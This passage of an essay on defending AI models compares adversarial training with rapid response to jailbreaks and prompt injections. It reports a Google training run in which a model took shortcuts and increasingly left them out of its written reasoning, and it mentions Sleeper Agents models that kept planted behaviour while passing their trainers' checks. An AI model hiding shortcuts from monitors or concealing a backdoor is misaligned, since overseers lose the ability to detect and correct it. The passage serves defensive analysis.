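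Minimax training requires the designers to specify the attacker class in advance and search it well, but if they succeed, the system withstands even the first attack. Rapid response doesn't require them to specify attackers in advance, but somebody has to notice an attack, and later attacks have to resemble it. Peng and colleagues assume that a slower review can recognise harmful answers after the model has given them, even if no filter can do so in time to stop them.

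The damage done before the fix also has to be tolerable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new working attack appears every 30 days and the developer takes three days to detect and block it. The system is then open to attack 10% of the time. Halving the response time would reduce this to 5%, as would adversarial training that made working attacks half as frequent, so the two approaches complement each other. For spam, where the harm grows with the number of successes, that is an improvement. For instructions on making a weapon, a single success may be too many, even if the developer blocks the attack quickly.

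OpenAI combines the two approaches in Atlas. What it calls a rapid response loop starts with the company's own attacker, so OpenAI can repair some weaknesses before any outsider finds them. It also plans to feed real attackers' methods into the loop. Anthropic deliberately left its classifiers unchanged during its 2025 contest. In normal operation, the company says, it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers and update the defence. The contest cannot show whether these measures would have stopped the winner in time.

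Detection is probably the weakest part of rapid response. Anthropic invites reports of universal jailbreaks that people find on public forums, but someone who intends to use a jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret. The victim of a prompt injection may never learn that an agent forwarded an email. Successful attacks that go undetected are missing from both the published records and the examples a developer could retrain on.

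### A penalty that taught a model to leave things out

Training can damage detection even when no adversary takes part. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied its shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

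The penalty depended on what the model wrote, so the model could avoid it by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them. Monitoring only the reasoning would have overstated the improvement. The *Sleeper Agents* models had likewise learned to pass their trainers' search for the planted behaviour while keeping it.

This is a reason for developers who rely on rapid response to keep at least one detection method out of training. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.
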